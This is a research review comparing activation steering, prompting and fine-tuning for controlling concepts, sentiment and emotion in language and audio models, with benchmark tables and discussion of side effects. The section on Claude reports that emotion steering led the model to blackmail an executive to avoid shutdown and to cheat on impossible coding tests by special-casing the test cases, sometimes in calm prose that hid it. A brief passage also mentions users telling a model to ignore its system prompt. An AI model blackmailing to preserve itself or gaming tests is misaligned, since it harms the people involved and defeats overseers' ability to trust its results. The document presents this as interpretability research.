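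| Method | Data for each concept | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating a prompt, all layers | 72 replies with the concept, and the prompts for them | 1.120 |
| Prompting | A description | 1.075 |
| Vector trained with RePS | 72 pairs of replies | 0.892 |
| LoRA | 72 replies with the concept | 0.602 |
| Sparse feature with high output score | A description of the feature | 0.546 |
| Difference in means | 72 replies with the concept, 72 without | 0.322 |

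All the steering methods that rival prompting learn from labelled examples, though a language model can write these cheaply. Sparse features, which need no labelled examples, score at best about half as high as prompting.

### Whether the concepts favour prompting

Neuronpedia's descriptions put sparse features at a disadvantage. If a feature's description is wrong, steering produces the feature's actual effect, but the judge scores the output against the description. Prompting avoids this mismatch because the prompt contains the same description. Wu, Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions tend to be about particular words rather than broader ideas, and that this explains at least part of the poor result.

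However, the difference-in-means vectors came from examples that GPT-4o-mini wrote to fit the descriptions, so wrong descriptions cannot explain their low scores. Prompts had the same targets and scored more than three times as high on average.

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) argues that AxBench's concepts are too fine-grained and aren't organized by subject or generality, and that its instructions are sampled at random rather than chosen to test particular concepts. A request to fix a spreadsheet, for example, gives a model little reason to mention apple trees, so a high score may reflect how well a method forces an irrelevant topic into a reply. This is less of a problem for tone, since almost any reply can be cheerful.

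*Steering LLMs?* also objects that developers have trained these models to follow prompts, not to respond well to edited activations. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that this training matters, since steering was far less effective on models after instruction training than before it. The comparison with prompting may therefore be unfair for a researcher who wants to know what a direction represents, but it is fair for someone choosing how to control a chatbot, because chatbots are instruction-trained models.

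A more serious limitation is that every AxBench concept has a description in words, so the benchmark cannot test whether steering is better for behaviour that people can recognise but not describe. Prompting would probably be weakest for this kind of behaviour.

### Whether a model can judge

GPT-4o-mini wrote the training examples and graded the results, and it may favour text that resembles its own. *MetaSteer* (2026) notes that steering research often uses the same model for both tasks. Any such bias would help methods that learn from the examples, including fine-tuning and trained vectors, more than it would help sparse features.

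Comparisons with human ratings suggest that the concept score is fairly reliable. Macocco and colleagues rated about 1,200 replies without knowing which method had produced them, and compared their ratings with those of their judge, a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. Agreement, measured by kappa (1 is perfect, 0 is chance level), was 0.78 for the presence of the concept, 0.62 for fluency and only 0.46 for following the instruction. In many of the disagreements, the instruction was something like "Explain a belief" and the reply defined the word "belief", which the judge accepted but the humans did not. *MetaSteer* checked GPT-4o-mini itself against one person's ratings of 50 outputs and found an agreement of about 0.70 on a similar scale.

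Language models used as judges are more reliable on averages than on individual comparisons. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) used DeepSeek and GPT-4o to judge the same comparisons. The main method's average gain was 15.25% with one judge and 15.42% with the other, but the judges agreed on only 73% of individual comparisons, excluding ties. Rewording the judge's instructions changed individual verdicts about as much as switching judges did.

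These errors are too small to explain a gap like the one between 1.075 and 0.191. They could matter for close results, such as the 0.045 lead of Heyman and Vandeputte's method over prompting in the larger model. After all, Arad and colleagues' rerun raised one score by 0.247 without changing how they chose the features.

### Tuning and running costs

AxBench gave steering more tuning than prompting. For each concept, it tried every vector at 14 strengths and kept the best, which took 70 graded replies, while each prompt got one attempt. Wu, Yu and colleagues widened this difference by searching for good training settings, with 72 runs for each combination of objective and method on the Gemma 2 models and 168 on larger ones. Similar tuning might well have improved the prompts.

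Yet the jump from 0.072 to 0.663 shows how much a poor training recipe can lower a steering method's score, and some other low scores in the ranking may have similar causes. A low score is therefore weaker evidence about a type of method than a high score is.

*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) uses a stricter procedure, choosing the learning rate for each concept using only the results on the other 499. Under this procedure, a small trained component called a shift adapter steered the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model nearly as well as LoRA did.

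Using steering outside a benchmark also requires tuning. *Steering LLMs?* tried 20 strengths on 20 instructions for every feature, which means generating and grading 400 replies before each feature is ready to use. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, reduce this work by training the strength together with the direction. They tune the training settings once for each layer of a model, and new vectors then need no search for a strength.

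The methods also differ in how much computation they add during use. A prompt adds tokens that the model must process with every request. A steering vector is a list of numbers added at one layer for each token, which takes very little arithmetic but requires software that can reach the activations. Bao and colleagues steer only four tokens of the prompt, the first two and the last two, and report that this cuts the extra computation of steering by a factor of 37. A merged LoRA update adds no computation, but a company that offers many personalities cannot merge them all into one model, and Wu, Yu and colleagues point out that swapping them during use does add computation.

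Prompting takes the least work to set up when one chatbot needs only one tone. Training becomes more attractive when the alternative is sending a long prompt with each of millions of requests.

### Newer and larger models

Wu, Yu and colleagues also tested Google's Gemma 3 models, with 100 concepts and much longer replies. These scores can be compared with each other but not with those for Gemma 2.

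| Method | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.486 | 1.547 |
| Steering vector, original objective | 1.219 | 1.228 |
| Steering vector, RePS | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| LoRA, RePS | 0.950 | 0.982 |
| LoReFT, RePS | 0.651 | 0.436 |

Prompting still scored clearly highest, and the preference objective raised scores less than it had in Gemma 2. A single vector did better here than either fine-tuning method, LoRA or LoReFT. The researchers caution that a more thorough search for settings might have helped both methods, so fine-tuning can probably do better than it did in this test.

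In Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model in any of these comparisons, Bao and colleagues' four-token edit scored 1.102 on 100 concepts, compared with 1.060 for prompting. Prompting did better on longer inputs, scoring 1.47 to the edit's 1.08 on arithmetic problems with prompts of about 1,000 tokens. The edited model also solved fewer of those problems, 79.2% compared with 93.4% for the prompted model. AxBench's score does not reflect this difference because it measures only whether a reply relates to the instruction.

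The simpler steering methods look worse on recent models. Macocco and colleagues tested three of them, including contrastive activation addition, on Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters and on SmolLM3. Whenever these methods added a concept, the replies became much less fluent and often repetitive. The methods also became less effective as the models got larger. Prompting and LoRA added concepts more successfully. Bao and colleagues found that steering became more effective with model size, but they trained their vectors on the model's output, whereas the methods Macocco and colleagues tested fit the activations of example texts.

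*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison so far. It tested 23 methods on the two Gemma 2 models and measured general abilities and safety as well as AxBench's three scores. No steering method expressed concepts more strongly than prompting without also causing more side effects overall. Heyman and Vandeputte's method was among those tested, so its lead on AxBench seems to come with side effects that AxBench mostly doesn't measure.

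Removing a concept is a harder test for prompting. In Macocco and colleagues' experiments, steering reduced toxic language more than prompting or fine-tuning did when the input was designed to provoke it. Wu, Yu and colleagues found that a prompt usually suppressed a concept better than a vector did. In Gemma 3 27B, the prompt scored 1.258 and the vector 1.031. But when users told that model to ignore its system prompt, the prompt scored only 0.275 on a set of simple rules, while the vector scored 0.734. Users have no similarly direct way to cancel an edit to the activations.

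## Controlling expressed emotion: steering, prompts and training compared

Most concepts in these benchmarks are topics, such as apple trees, and readers can easily agree on whether a reply mentions the topic. Emotion is harder to score because a reply can be slightly or very sad, or sad and angry at once, and two readers may rate it differently.

Prompting beat steering in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, a benchmark with separate targets for sentiment. Prompting scored about 3.0 overall, while steering vectors trained with RePS averaged about 2.37 on sentiment across three models. Steering could match or beat prompting when the targets were very general. RePS needs labelled pairs of replies, and methods that skip this training, such as difference in means and PCA, did worse, so the result gives little support to label-free control of emotion.

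### Finding a sentiment direction without labels

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) tested how much labels help in finding a direction for sentiment. They filled a template ("I thought this movie was…") with positive or negative words and recorded the activations of GPT-2 and Pythia models at the adjective. Two of their methods, PCA and K-means, ignored the labels. K-means sorts the activations into two groups, and the direction is the difference between the groups' averages. The other three methods used the labels: difference in means, logistic regression, and distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction by its effect on the model's answer.

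The label-free directions were similar to the labelled ones. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the difference-in-means direction had a cosine similarity of 0.83 with the K-means direction and 0.95 with the PCA direction.

To test whether the directions affect the model's answers, the researchers paired texts of opposite sentiment and copied the projection from one text to the other:

*h*′ = *h* + (*p*′ − *p*)*u*

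Here *p* is the text's projection on the direction *u*, and *p*′ is its partner's projection. If *p* is 2 and *p*′ is 9, the swap adds 7*u*. This sets the projection to a value the model produces by itself, so it avoids the unnaturally large values that steering often needs. The table shows how often the swap reversed the answer of a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, using the best layer for each method.

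| Method | Uses labels | Template reviews | Stanford Sentiment Treebank |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | Yes | 100% | 53.5% |
| Difference in means | Yes | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| Logistic regression | Yes | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| K-means | No | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| PCA | No | 72.7% | 12.3% |
| Random direction | – | 0% | 0.6% |

On real film-review sentences from the Treebank, K-means came within three points of the difference-in-means method, so knowing which adjectives were positive added little. Training the direction on the model's answers helped far more, but it requires knowing the right answers.

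The researchers also made the task easy for K-means and PCA. The template reviews were nearly identical except that each contained a strongly positive or negative adjective, so sentiment was bound to be the main difference between them. They had none of the random words and opinions that misled CCS. Choosing such inputs is a mild form of supervision, though it takes only a few dozen adjectives.

Other tests show that the models relied on the direction. When Tigges and colleagues removed it, a model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy at classifying Treebank sentences. Removing it only at commas accounted for 36 of those 76 points, apparently because the model summarizes a clause's sentiment at the comma that ends it. Khan, Ather and colleagues later found losses of only a point or two in newer models, after subtracting the effect of random removals, so models may differ in how much they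 depend on such directions.

To test expression rather than recognition, the researchers had a model continue a glowing film review while they added larger and larger negative multiples of the direction. The continuations became steadily more negative and stayed mostly coherent. A single direction may still be too simple. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) compares positive and negative versions of the same event and argues that the difference also depends on how the language is used.

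### Intensity and mixed emotions

A sentiment direction distinguishes positive from negative but not anger from fear. Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues (2024), in *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models*, computed a vector for each of six emotions from about 5,000 labelled Reddit comments:

*v* = average activation for the emotion − average activation for the other emotions

They added these vectors at three layers of Alpaca-7B, an early chatbot model, while it answered 49 open questions and 50 factual ones. On the open questions, a classifier's score for the intended emotion rose as the steering got stronger. Answers to factual questions, such as what the capital of France is, hardly changed in tone.

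The vectors also contained more than emotion. When steered with a "positive" vector built from restaurant reviews, the model described family life in 1980 mainly in terms of breakfast, lunch and dinner. When steered strongly towards sadness, it repeated the word "sadly" instead of describing a fictional character.

Konen and colleagues argue that steering gives finer control than prompting because its strength is a number, whereas prompts allow only steps such as "positive" and "very positive". Their experiment doesn't test this, since they tried only one prompt wording for each emotion and never asked for different degrees of it. The finding that ten intensity words produced only five distinct outcomes gives the argument some support, but that experiment was about numerical allocations, not mood.

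In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can perceive the gradations by having 190 participants rate steered texts. They computed new vectors from about 54,000 labelled comments and added them at every layer of an "uncensored" version of Llama 3 8B, chosen because it responded better to steering than the standard version. Each participant read the model's replies to one prompt, steered towards six emotions at eight strengths from 0 to 0.35, and rated every reply from 0 to 7 for each of the six emotions and for comprehensibility.

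| Intended emotion | Average rating without steering | Average rating at strength 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 | 4.86 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 4.80 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.83 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 3.54 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 3.10 |
| Surprise | 1.47 | 1.18 |

Five of the six emotions became clearly stronger. Joy peaked at 4.63 at a steering strength of 0.30, then declined as the strength increased further. Comprehensibility began to fall at strengths of about 0.15 to 0.2, most steeply for disgust and surprise and only slightly for joy and sadness. The highest ratings for disgust and fear therefore come from texts that were already harder to understand, so the usable range is narrower than the table suggests.

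Participants disagreed a good deal. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the reliability of a single rater was between 0.24 and 0.43 for the five emotions that responded to steering. Averaging ten raters raised it to between 0.71 and 0.87. For surprise, the average of ten reached only 0.28. Asking one or two colleagues whether a reply sounds sad enough will therefore give a developer an unreliable answer.

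An automatic classifier's average ratings followed the human averages closely across strengths for disgust, fear and sadness, with correlations above 0.97. The correlations were lower for joy (0.81) and anger (0.76), and only 0.16 for surprise. Each correlation compares only eight pairs of averages, one per strength, so a high value shows that the classifier can follow a trend, but not that it can rate a single reply.

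The classifier was much worse at detecting mixtures. When the researchers steered towards anger, people perceived more anger but also more disgust and sadness. Steering towards fear also made the texts seem sadder. The classifier mostly registered one emotion, while its scores for the others stayed flat or fell. For anger, it mainly registered disgust, with that score rising from 0.2 to more than 0.5 while its anger score rose only from about 0.05 to 0.2.

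This is partly because the classifier divides a total probability of 1 among the emotions, so two emotions cannot both score above 0.5, whereas a person can rate the same text 6 for both anger and disgust. Studies that rely on such classifiers will tend to report purer emotions than readers perceive. Diallo and colleagues never tried to produce a chosen blend, for instance by adding two vectors, so the mixtures they observed were only by-products. They also did not test prompts, so it remains unknown whether prompting for "slightly afraid" and "terrified" would have given readers an equally good range.

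### Emotion circuits against prompts and vectors

Konen and colleagues compared their vectors with prompts that asked the model to answer in a particular manner, such as positive or angry. Asking for a positive or negative answer barely changed the average score, while asking for a specific emotion had a much stronger effect. The model, Alpaca, followed instructions poorly by present standards, so this is a weak test of prompting.

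*Do LLMs "Feel"?* makes a more demanding comparison, testing prompts and steering vectors against a third method that changes selected neurons and attention heads throughout the network. The paper calls each set of these components a circuit.

The researchers had GPT-4o-mini write 480 short descriptions of everyday events, without emotional words, and asked Llama 3.2 3B to respond to each with anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise and disgust in turn. They kept the replies that GPT-4o-mini judged to match the requested emotion. For each event, they subtracted the average activation across the six emotions from the activation for each emotion, which removed most of the activation specific to the event. They then averaged these differences over all events to get a direction for each emotion at each layer.

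They then chose neurons by how much each one adds along the direction:

contribution = *g* × (*w* · *v*)

Here *g* is the neuron's activation, *w* is the list of numbers it adds to the residual stream per unit of activation, and *v* is the emotion direction. A neuron with an activation of 2 and a product *w* · *v* of 0.5 contributes 1. A neuron with an activation of 5 and a product of 0.1 contributes 0.5, so it ranks lower even though it is more active.

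The researchers had to test heads by experiment, switching off one at a time and measuring how far the projection on the emotion direction fell. To decide how many components to take from each layer, they slightly changed the output of each attention and MLP part and measured how far the final activation moved towards the emotion. They then divided a total of 560 components among the model's 56 parts, giving every part a minimum and the influential parts more.

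Switching off the two to four highest-ranked neurons in each layer sharply reduced the projection. Switching off many more had little further effect, and switching off random neurons had almost none. Circuits for different emotions shared few neurons but almost half of their attention heads, which suggests that the heads carry general emotional information while the neurons are more specific to each emotion.

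To control the model, the researchers deleted the emotion instruction and added to each selected component its average difference for the desired emotion. They tested all three methods on 480 new event descriptions. They again used GPT-4o-mini to assess whether each reply's style matched the emotion, and checked its assessments by hand. They repeated the tests on Qwen2.5 7B with the strength of the circuits doubled.

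| Emotion | Llama: prompt | Llama: vector | Llama: circuit | Qwen: prompt | Qwen: vector | Qwen: circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 100% | 93.3% | 98.1% | 95.8% | 0.6% | 18.3% |
| Sadness | 99.8% | 96.0% | 100% | 87.3% | 4.9% | 56.7% |
| Happiness | 97.5% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 90.8% | 93.3% | 86.7% |
| Fear | 99.6% | 96.9% | 100% | 93.5% | 0% | 40.6% |
| Surprise | 97.5% | 67.7% | 100% | 94.2% | 92.6% | 94.8% |
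| Disgust | 99.4% | 93.8% | 100% | 88.3% | 3.7% | 100% |
| Average | 98.96% | 91.22% | 99.65% | 91.7% | 32.5% | 66.2% |

According to the paper's summary, circuits surpass prompting, but this holds only for Llama, where circuits failed about 10 times and prompting about 30, out of 2,880 replies. In Qwen, the prompt beat the circuits by about 25 points on average.

The researchers suggest that safety training makes it harder to produce negative emotions in Qwen by editing its activations. Prompting produced the same emotions readily, so Qwen has no general difficulty expressing them. The settings may instead suit Llama better than Qwen. The circuits also worked better in Qwen when the emotion fitted the event, which makes them less useful for overriding the expected emotion. They produced sadness in 95.6% of replies to bad news but only 31.9% of replies to good news, and happiness in all replies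 to good news but 60% of replies to bad news.

This method uses labels from the start, both in the prompt, which names the emotion, and in the judge's filter. The circuits copy what a prompt does, much as Heyman and Vandeputte's edits do, so it is hard to build them for a mood that no prompt produces. The test also checks only whether the emotion is present, not how intense it is or whether the reply mixes it with others. Almost every Llama reply passes, so the test can no longer distinguish between good methods.

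### Tone and conduct in Claude

Changing an emotion inside a model can change what the model does as well as how it sounds. Sofroniew and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence, from Claude Sonnet 4.5. They built emotion vectors from labelled stories that the model had written, 1,200 for each emotion, and read a sample of the stories for 30 emotions to check that they conveyed the intended feeling. For each emotion, they averaged the activations from the 50th token of each story onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent, and subtracted the average over all emotions. They also removed the directions along which activations on neutral conversations varied most.

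Steering recognisably changed the tone of Claude's replies. In one test, a user believes that their paintings predict disasters. Without steering, Claude politely suggested that the user was remembering the paintings that seemed to come true and forgetting the others. When the researchers added the "loving" vector at 10% of the average activation length, Claude called the paintings a gift and encouraged the user to paint hope. When they subtracted the "calm" vector at the same strength, Claude swore at the user and demanded that they see a psychiatrist immediately.

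In these replies the advice changed along with the tone. Across the whole test, adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vector increased sycophancy, while subtracting any of them reduced it but made the replies harsher. Warmth training similarly made models more likely to agree with false beliefs. Two very different methods therefore increased warmth and sycophancy together, which supports Ibrahim and colleagues' suggestion that models learn this combination from human writing.

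The effects on behaviour were larger. The researchers used a scenario in which Claude can blackmail an executive who is about to shut it down. They also used programming tasks whose tests no honest solution can pass, where a model can either admit that the task is impossible or cheat, for example by writing code that recognises the test cases.

| Steering | Effect |
|---|---|
| "Desperate" added at 5% | Blackmail in 72% of runs |
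| "Calm" subtracted at 5% | Blackmail in 66% of runs |
| "Calm" added, or "desperate" subtracted, at 5% | No blackmail |
| "Desperate" from −10% to +10% | Cheating rises from about 5% to about 70% |
| "Calm" from −10% to +10% | Cheating falls from about 65% to about 10% |

Adding the "angry" vector increased blackmail up to a strength of about 2.5%, but beyond that the rate fell. At 10%, Claude revealed the executive's affair to the entire company and so lost its leverage. The "happy" and "sad" vectors both reduced blackmail, so ranking emotions from positive to negative would not have predicted their effects.

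Visible emotion did not reliably show these changes. Subtracting "calm" produced clear signs in the text, such as interjections in capital letters while Claude worked out how to cheat. When the researchers added "desperate", Claude could cheat in prose that sounded composed. A classifier or human reader judging that transcript only by its tone would have concluded that the steering had failed.

The study does not compare the vectors with prompts or fine-tuning. The researchers steered with one emotion at a time and mostly measured the model's behavior, so they do not report how intense the emotion seemed to readers. Instructing the model to act desperate might have similar effects on its behavior.

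### Emotion neurons in models that hear and speak

Several groups have looked for units linked to emotion in audio-language models, which accept speech as well as text. *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (Zhao, Schuller and Sisman, 2026) studied three open models on a recognition task, in which the model classifies the speaker's emotion in an audio clip as one of five options.

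The researchers used labelled clips that a model had classified correctly. For each emotion, they computed the share of tokens at which each MLP neuron was active, and then compared several ways of ranking the neurons from these shares. One ranks neurons by how often they are active for an emotion. Another ranks them by the margin between a neuron's highest share and its second highest. The table shows both scores for anger for two invented neurons.

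| Neuron | Active for anger | Active for joy | Active for sadness | Frequency score | Margin score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Ranking by frequency puts neuron A, which is active for nearly everything, above neuron B, which is active mainly for anger. Ranking by margin reverses that order. In the experiments, ranking by frequency did not isolate emotion-specific neurons. Ranking by margin worked well, as did ranking by the distance between a neuron's share for one emotion and its average share.

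Switching off the top 0.5% of neurons by margin lowered accuracy on clips with the matching emotion by 11.7 to 14.6 percentage points, depending on the model. Accuracy on the other emotions rose slightly on average. The models therefore depend on these neurons to recognise the matching emotion. Amplifying the same neurons, by multiplying their activations by a constant greater than one, had a weaker effect and raised accuracy on that emotion by only 1.9 to 3.4 points.

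Amplifying the right neurons requires knowing which emotion the clip contains. Zhao and colleagues therefore tried three strategies for clips whose emotion is unknown:

- Two passes: let the model answer once, then amplify the neurons for the emotion it chose and ask again.
- Mixture: amplify the neurons for every emotion, but weight each set by how active it already is.
- Union: amplify the neurons for all emotions equally.

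The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, averaged over three datasets, when the researchers used their highest strength.

| Model | Two passes | Mixture | Union | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | +0.5 | +0.9 | +0.3 | 0.0 |
| Kimi-Audio | −2.1 | −0.1 | −3.2 | −0.6 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | +0.1 | +0.7 | +1.0 | −0.6 |

None of the strategies helped all three models. One percentage point is only 10 of the 1,000 clips in each of the two smaller datasets, so the gains are too small to matter much in practice. The researchers suspect that sets of neurons for different emotions interfere with each other when amplified together. Using two passes can also reinforce a wrong first answer. The paper calls these strategies label-free. Applying them requires no labels, but finding the neurons required clips with emotion labels.

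The same approach can control expression. Zhao, Ulgen and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron-Level Emotion Control in Speech-Generative Large Audio-Language Models*, asked three models to repeat a neutral recording in a happy, angry, sad or surprised voice without changing the words. With prompting alone, according to a speech classifier, the models produced the requested emotion in only about 25% of attempts for Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio each, and 2.1% for MiniCPM-o.

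The researchers chose neurons from the successful attempts, in which the classifier detected the requested emotion and at most 15% of the words were wrong. They then repeated the prompt while amplifying those neurons. The next table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Omni. The word error rate counts wrong, missing and added words as a share of the original words, so it can exceed 100%.

| Amplification | Gain in matches, speech classifier | Gain in matches, Qwen3-Omni as judge | Word error rate |
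|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 19.0% |
| Activations doubled | 4.3 points | 3.6 points | 29.7% |
| Activations tripled | 8.9 points | 20.7 points | 203.7% |

Tripling the activations raised matches the most but ruined the content. The voice still sounded natural, so a listener who didn't have the original sentence might not have noticed the errors. Weaker amplification kept the word error rate within two points of the original but raised matches by at most two points.

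Twenty people compared 100 pairs of recordings made with and without doubling. They preferred the steered version for emotion in 62% of comparisons and the unsteered version in 27%, which is good evidence that the neurons audibly affect expression. Both recordings in each pair used the same instruction, so the result supports adding steering to a prompt but not replacing the prompt with it. The effect also varied by model. Doubling barely changed the match rate in MiniCPM-o, and in Kimi-Audio the gain was 1.2 points according to one judge and 7.7 according to the other, for the same recordings.

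The judges disagreed even before any steering, with the speech classifier detecting happiness in 45.4% of Qwen2.5-Omni's attempts at happy speech and the other judge in 10.1%. When people instead of the classifier picked the successful attempts, the selected neurons also changed, overlapping with the original sets by only 12% on average. Steering the neurons chosen with human labels produced slightly smaller emotional gains but about half the extra word errors.

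Emotion neurons found in one language may not work in another. In *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, Zhao, Koehn and colleagues (2026) identified these neurons separately for 12 languages and found that the sets hardly overlapped. More data from a single language did not help. They propose pooling evidence across languages to find neurons with consistent effects.

Steering also works inside dedicated text-to-speech systems. *EmoSteer-TTS* (2025) computes its vectors from pairs of neutral and emotional recordings, without training. *EmoShift* (2026) trains a vector for each emotion inside the speech model, which places it between steering and fine-tuning. Both rely on emotion labels that people have already assigned.

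### The missing three-way comparison

None of these studies compares prompting, steering and fine-tuning for emotion on the same model, with the same inputs and the same judge. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) covers all three methods and 50 behaviours, but it uses GPT-4 for prompting and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B for steering and fine-tuning, so an advantage for prompting could be due to GPT-4 being the better model.

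Maiya and colleagues came closer to a direct comparison by using steering, prompting and fine-tuning to give the same open models sarcastic, loving and other characters. Fine-tuning did best in their tests of persistence and coherence. But a character includes opinions and habits as well as a mood, so the tests don't isolate expressed emotion, and the judge they used may have favoured the trained models.

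Two studies that compared prompting with training for controlling expressed emotion got opposite results. Sahler and Jentzsch's best prompt slightly outperformed a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, while Kim's training brought a small Llama model closer to a numerical emotion target than a system prompt did. Sahler and Jentzsch used few training examples and Kim optimised directly for the target, so the amount and kind of training may explain the difference.

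Combining results across studies is difficult because they differ in what they count as success.

| Study | Where labels entered | Judge of the emotion | Intensity | Mixed emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tigges and colleagues | Choice of adjectives; some methods also used their labels | Mainly the model's own answers | Several strengths in one demonstration | Not tested |
| Konen and colleagues | Labelled reviews and comments | Classifiers | Several strengths | Not tested |
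| Diallo and colleagues | Labelled comments | 190 people and a classifier | Rated from 0 to 7 | Perceived, but not requested |
| *Do LLMs "Feel"?* | Emotion named in the prompt; filter by GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini, with manual checks | Not tested | Not tested |
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Emotion named in the story prompt | Researchers reading transcripts; mostly conduct | Several strengths, without reader ratings | Not tested |
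| Zhao and colleagues, recognition | Labelled clips | Labels of the test clips | Several strengths | Not tested |
| Zhao and colleagues, speech | Emotion named in the prompt; filter by a classifier or people | Two models and 20 listeners | Several strengths, without intensity ratings | Not tested |

Only K-means and PCA found their directions without labels, and Tigges and colleagues tested those directions mainly on how a model judges sentiment. Two other controls, not in the table, needed few labels. OpenAI's sentiment neuron changed the tone of generated reviews, and Radwan's valence axis affected generated text in some model families but not others. Neither study compared its control with prompting for the same mood.

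## What else changes when a unit is steered

When researchers steered Claude towards warmth, its advice changed along with its tone. Making a chatbot more cheerful might also change its accuracy or politics, and a test that scores only cheerfulness would miss this. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) distinguishes efficacy (whether steering changes the intended property) from specificity (whether it changes only that property). AxBench's fluency and instruction scores measure a small part of specificity.

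### Why one push moves several behaviours

Directions overlap, so steering along one can shift the projections on a great many others at once. Suppose cheerfulness and agreement with the user each have a direction of length one, and the cosine similarity between them is 0.3. Adding 8 along the cheerfulness direction then raises the projection on the agreement direction by 8 × 0.3 = 2.4. Most cosines are probably far below 0.3, but even a cosine of 0.05 gives a shift of 0.4. If the superposition hypothesis is right, some overlap is unavoidable.

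Whether a shift of 2.4 is large depends on how much the projection normally varies. If it varies by about 5 between texts, the shift is unremarkable, but if it varies by 0.5, later layers receive a value that almost never occurs normally. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) criticises existing methods for treating shifts in all directions as equally costly. It defines collateral damage as the expected unintended shift towards directions other than the target. On six benchmarks with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, average damage and accuracy had a correlation below −0.9. But stronger steering would tend to both increase the damage and lower accuracy, so the correlation doesn't prove that one causes the other.

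Steering one direction can also change the behavior tied to a perpendicular direction, because later layers may use one unit for several purposes. If cheerful people in the training text tend to agree with whoever they are talking to, a later layer may compute agreement partly from cheerfulness. Raising cheerfulness then raises agreement too, even if the two directions are perpendicular at the steered layer. This may be why the sarcasm feature in GPT-4o could also cause factual errors.

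Strong steering can also do damage unrelated to the steered unit's meaning. Most current transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each attention or MLP block. If an activation has length 10 and steering adds a perpendicular vector of length 10, the result has length 14.1. After rescaling, everything in the original activation is 29% weaker than it would be without steering, including whatever the model uses for arithmetic.

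It is hard to predict a steering vector's side effects from a list of its features. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla broke down steering vectors for 950 concepts into sparse features of Gemma 2 2B. The features for the intended concept were among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, which was no better than chance. Poor feature descriptions may partly explain this result.

### Social bias in Claude 3 Sonnet

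Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was an early attempt to measure side effects. A few months after the Golden Gate Bridge demonstrations, researchers took 29 features related to social bias and political ideology from the largest autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet and steered with each at strengths from −20 to 20. At each setting, they ran two knowledge tests and BBQ, a set of questions that tests whether a model relies on stereotypes about age, gender, disability and other traits. They also asked multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration.

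Steering between −5 and 5 had little effect on accuracy on MMLU, the broad knowledge test. Accuracy fell sharply outside that range, and the model could become unusable at the extremes. The researchers called the range a "sweet spot" and were surprised that it was the same for all 29 features.

Within the sweet spot, features often affected topics that their names didn't suggest. One feature, named "gender bias awareness", is active in discussions of gender bias. Raising it from −5 to 5 increased the age bias score by 13%, although it isn't necessarily active in texts about age. It also increased the gender bias score by 10%, even though its name might suggest that it would make the model fairer.

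The political features behaved similarly. A feature for opposition to abortion increased anti-abortion answers by 50%. It also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while the feature about immigration changed them by only 3.9%. The researchers suspect that the underlying concepts are correlated, which seems plausible because the two opinions often appear together in the political writing a model learns from.

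Steering with a feature for multiple perspectives at a strength of 5 lowered the age bias score by 17% and the disability bias score by 7% without reducing accuracy on BBQ, though the overall bias score fell by only about 3%. Steering with a feature for neutrality reduced bias in all nine categories but may have slightly reduced accuracy.

The smaller changes may be noise, because the researchers estimated each answer's probability from only ten samples, and the estimates were visibly noisy even at steering strengths near zero. They also steered while the model was reading the question, so some effects may come from how it understood the question. And 29 features out of 34 million is too small a sample to show much about how common such surprises are.

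In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues later reduced bias with eight steering vectors, one for each type of bias, computed from labelled questions in part of BBQ. Scores improved by 12.8% on BBQ, 8.3% on a second test and 1% on a third, and steering beat prompting in every case. The gains were smaller on the two tests not used to tune the vectors, which may mean that the vectors partly encode BBQ's format.

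### Loss of ability from amplifying refusal

A sweet spot is useful only if the intended effect appears inside it. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak et al., 2024) describes a case in which it mostly didn't. The researchers wanted Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, to refuse more unsafe requests. They trained an autoencoder with 24,576 features on the model's sixth layer and recorded which features were active while the model refused one request. They then tested the features that were active on at least two tokens, of which there were fewer than 100, and chose the one that most consistently increased refusals.

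Clamping features generally started to change replies only at values above 10. The table shows results for the chosen feature clamped at 10 and 12, and for a system prompt that told the model to consider safety before answering. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Measure | Unsteered | System prompt | Feature at 10 | Feature at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests refused | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
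| Safe requests refused | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
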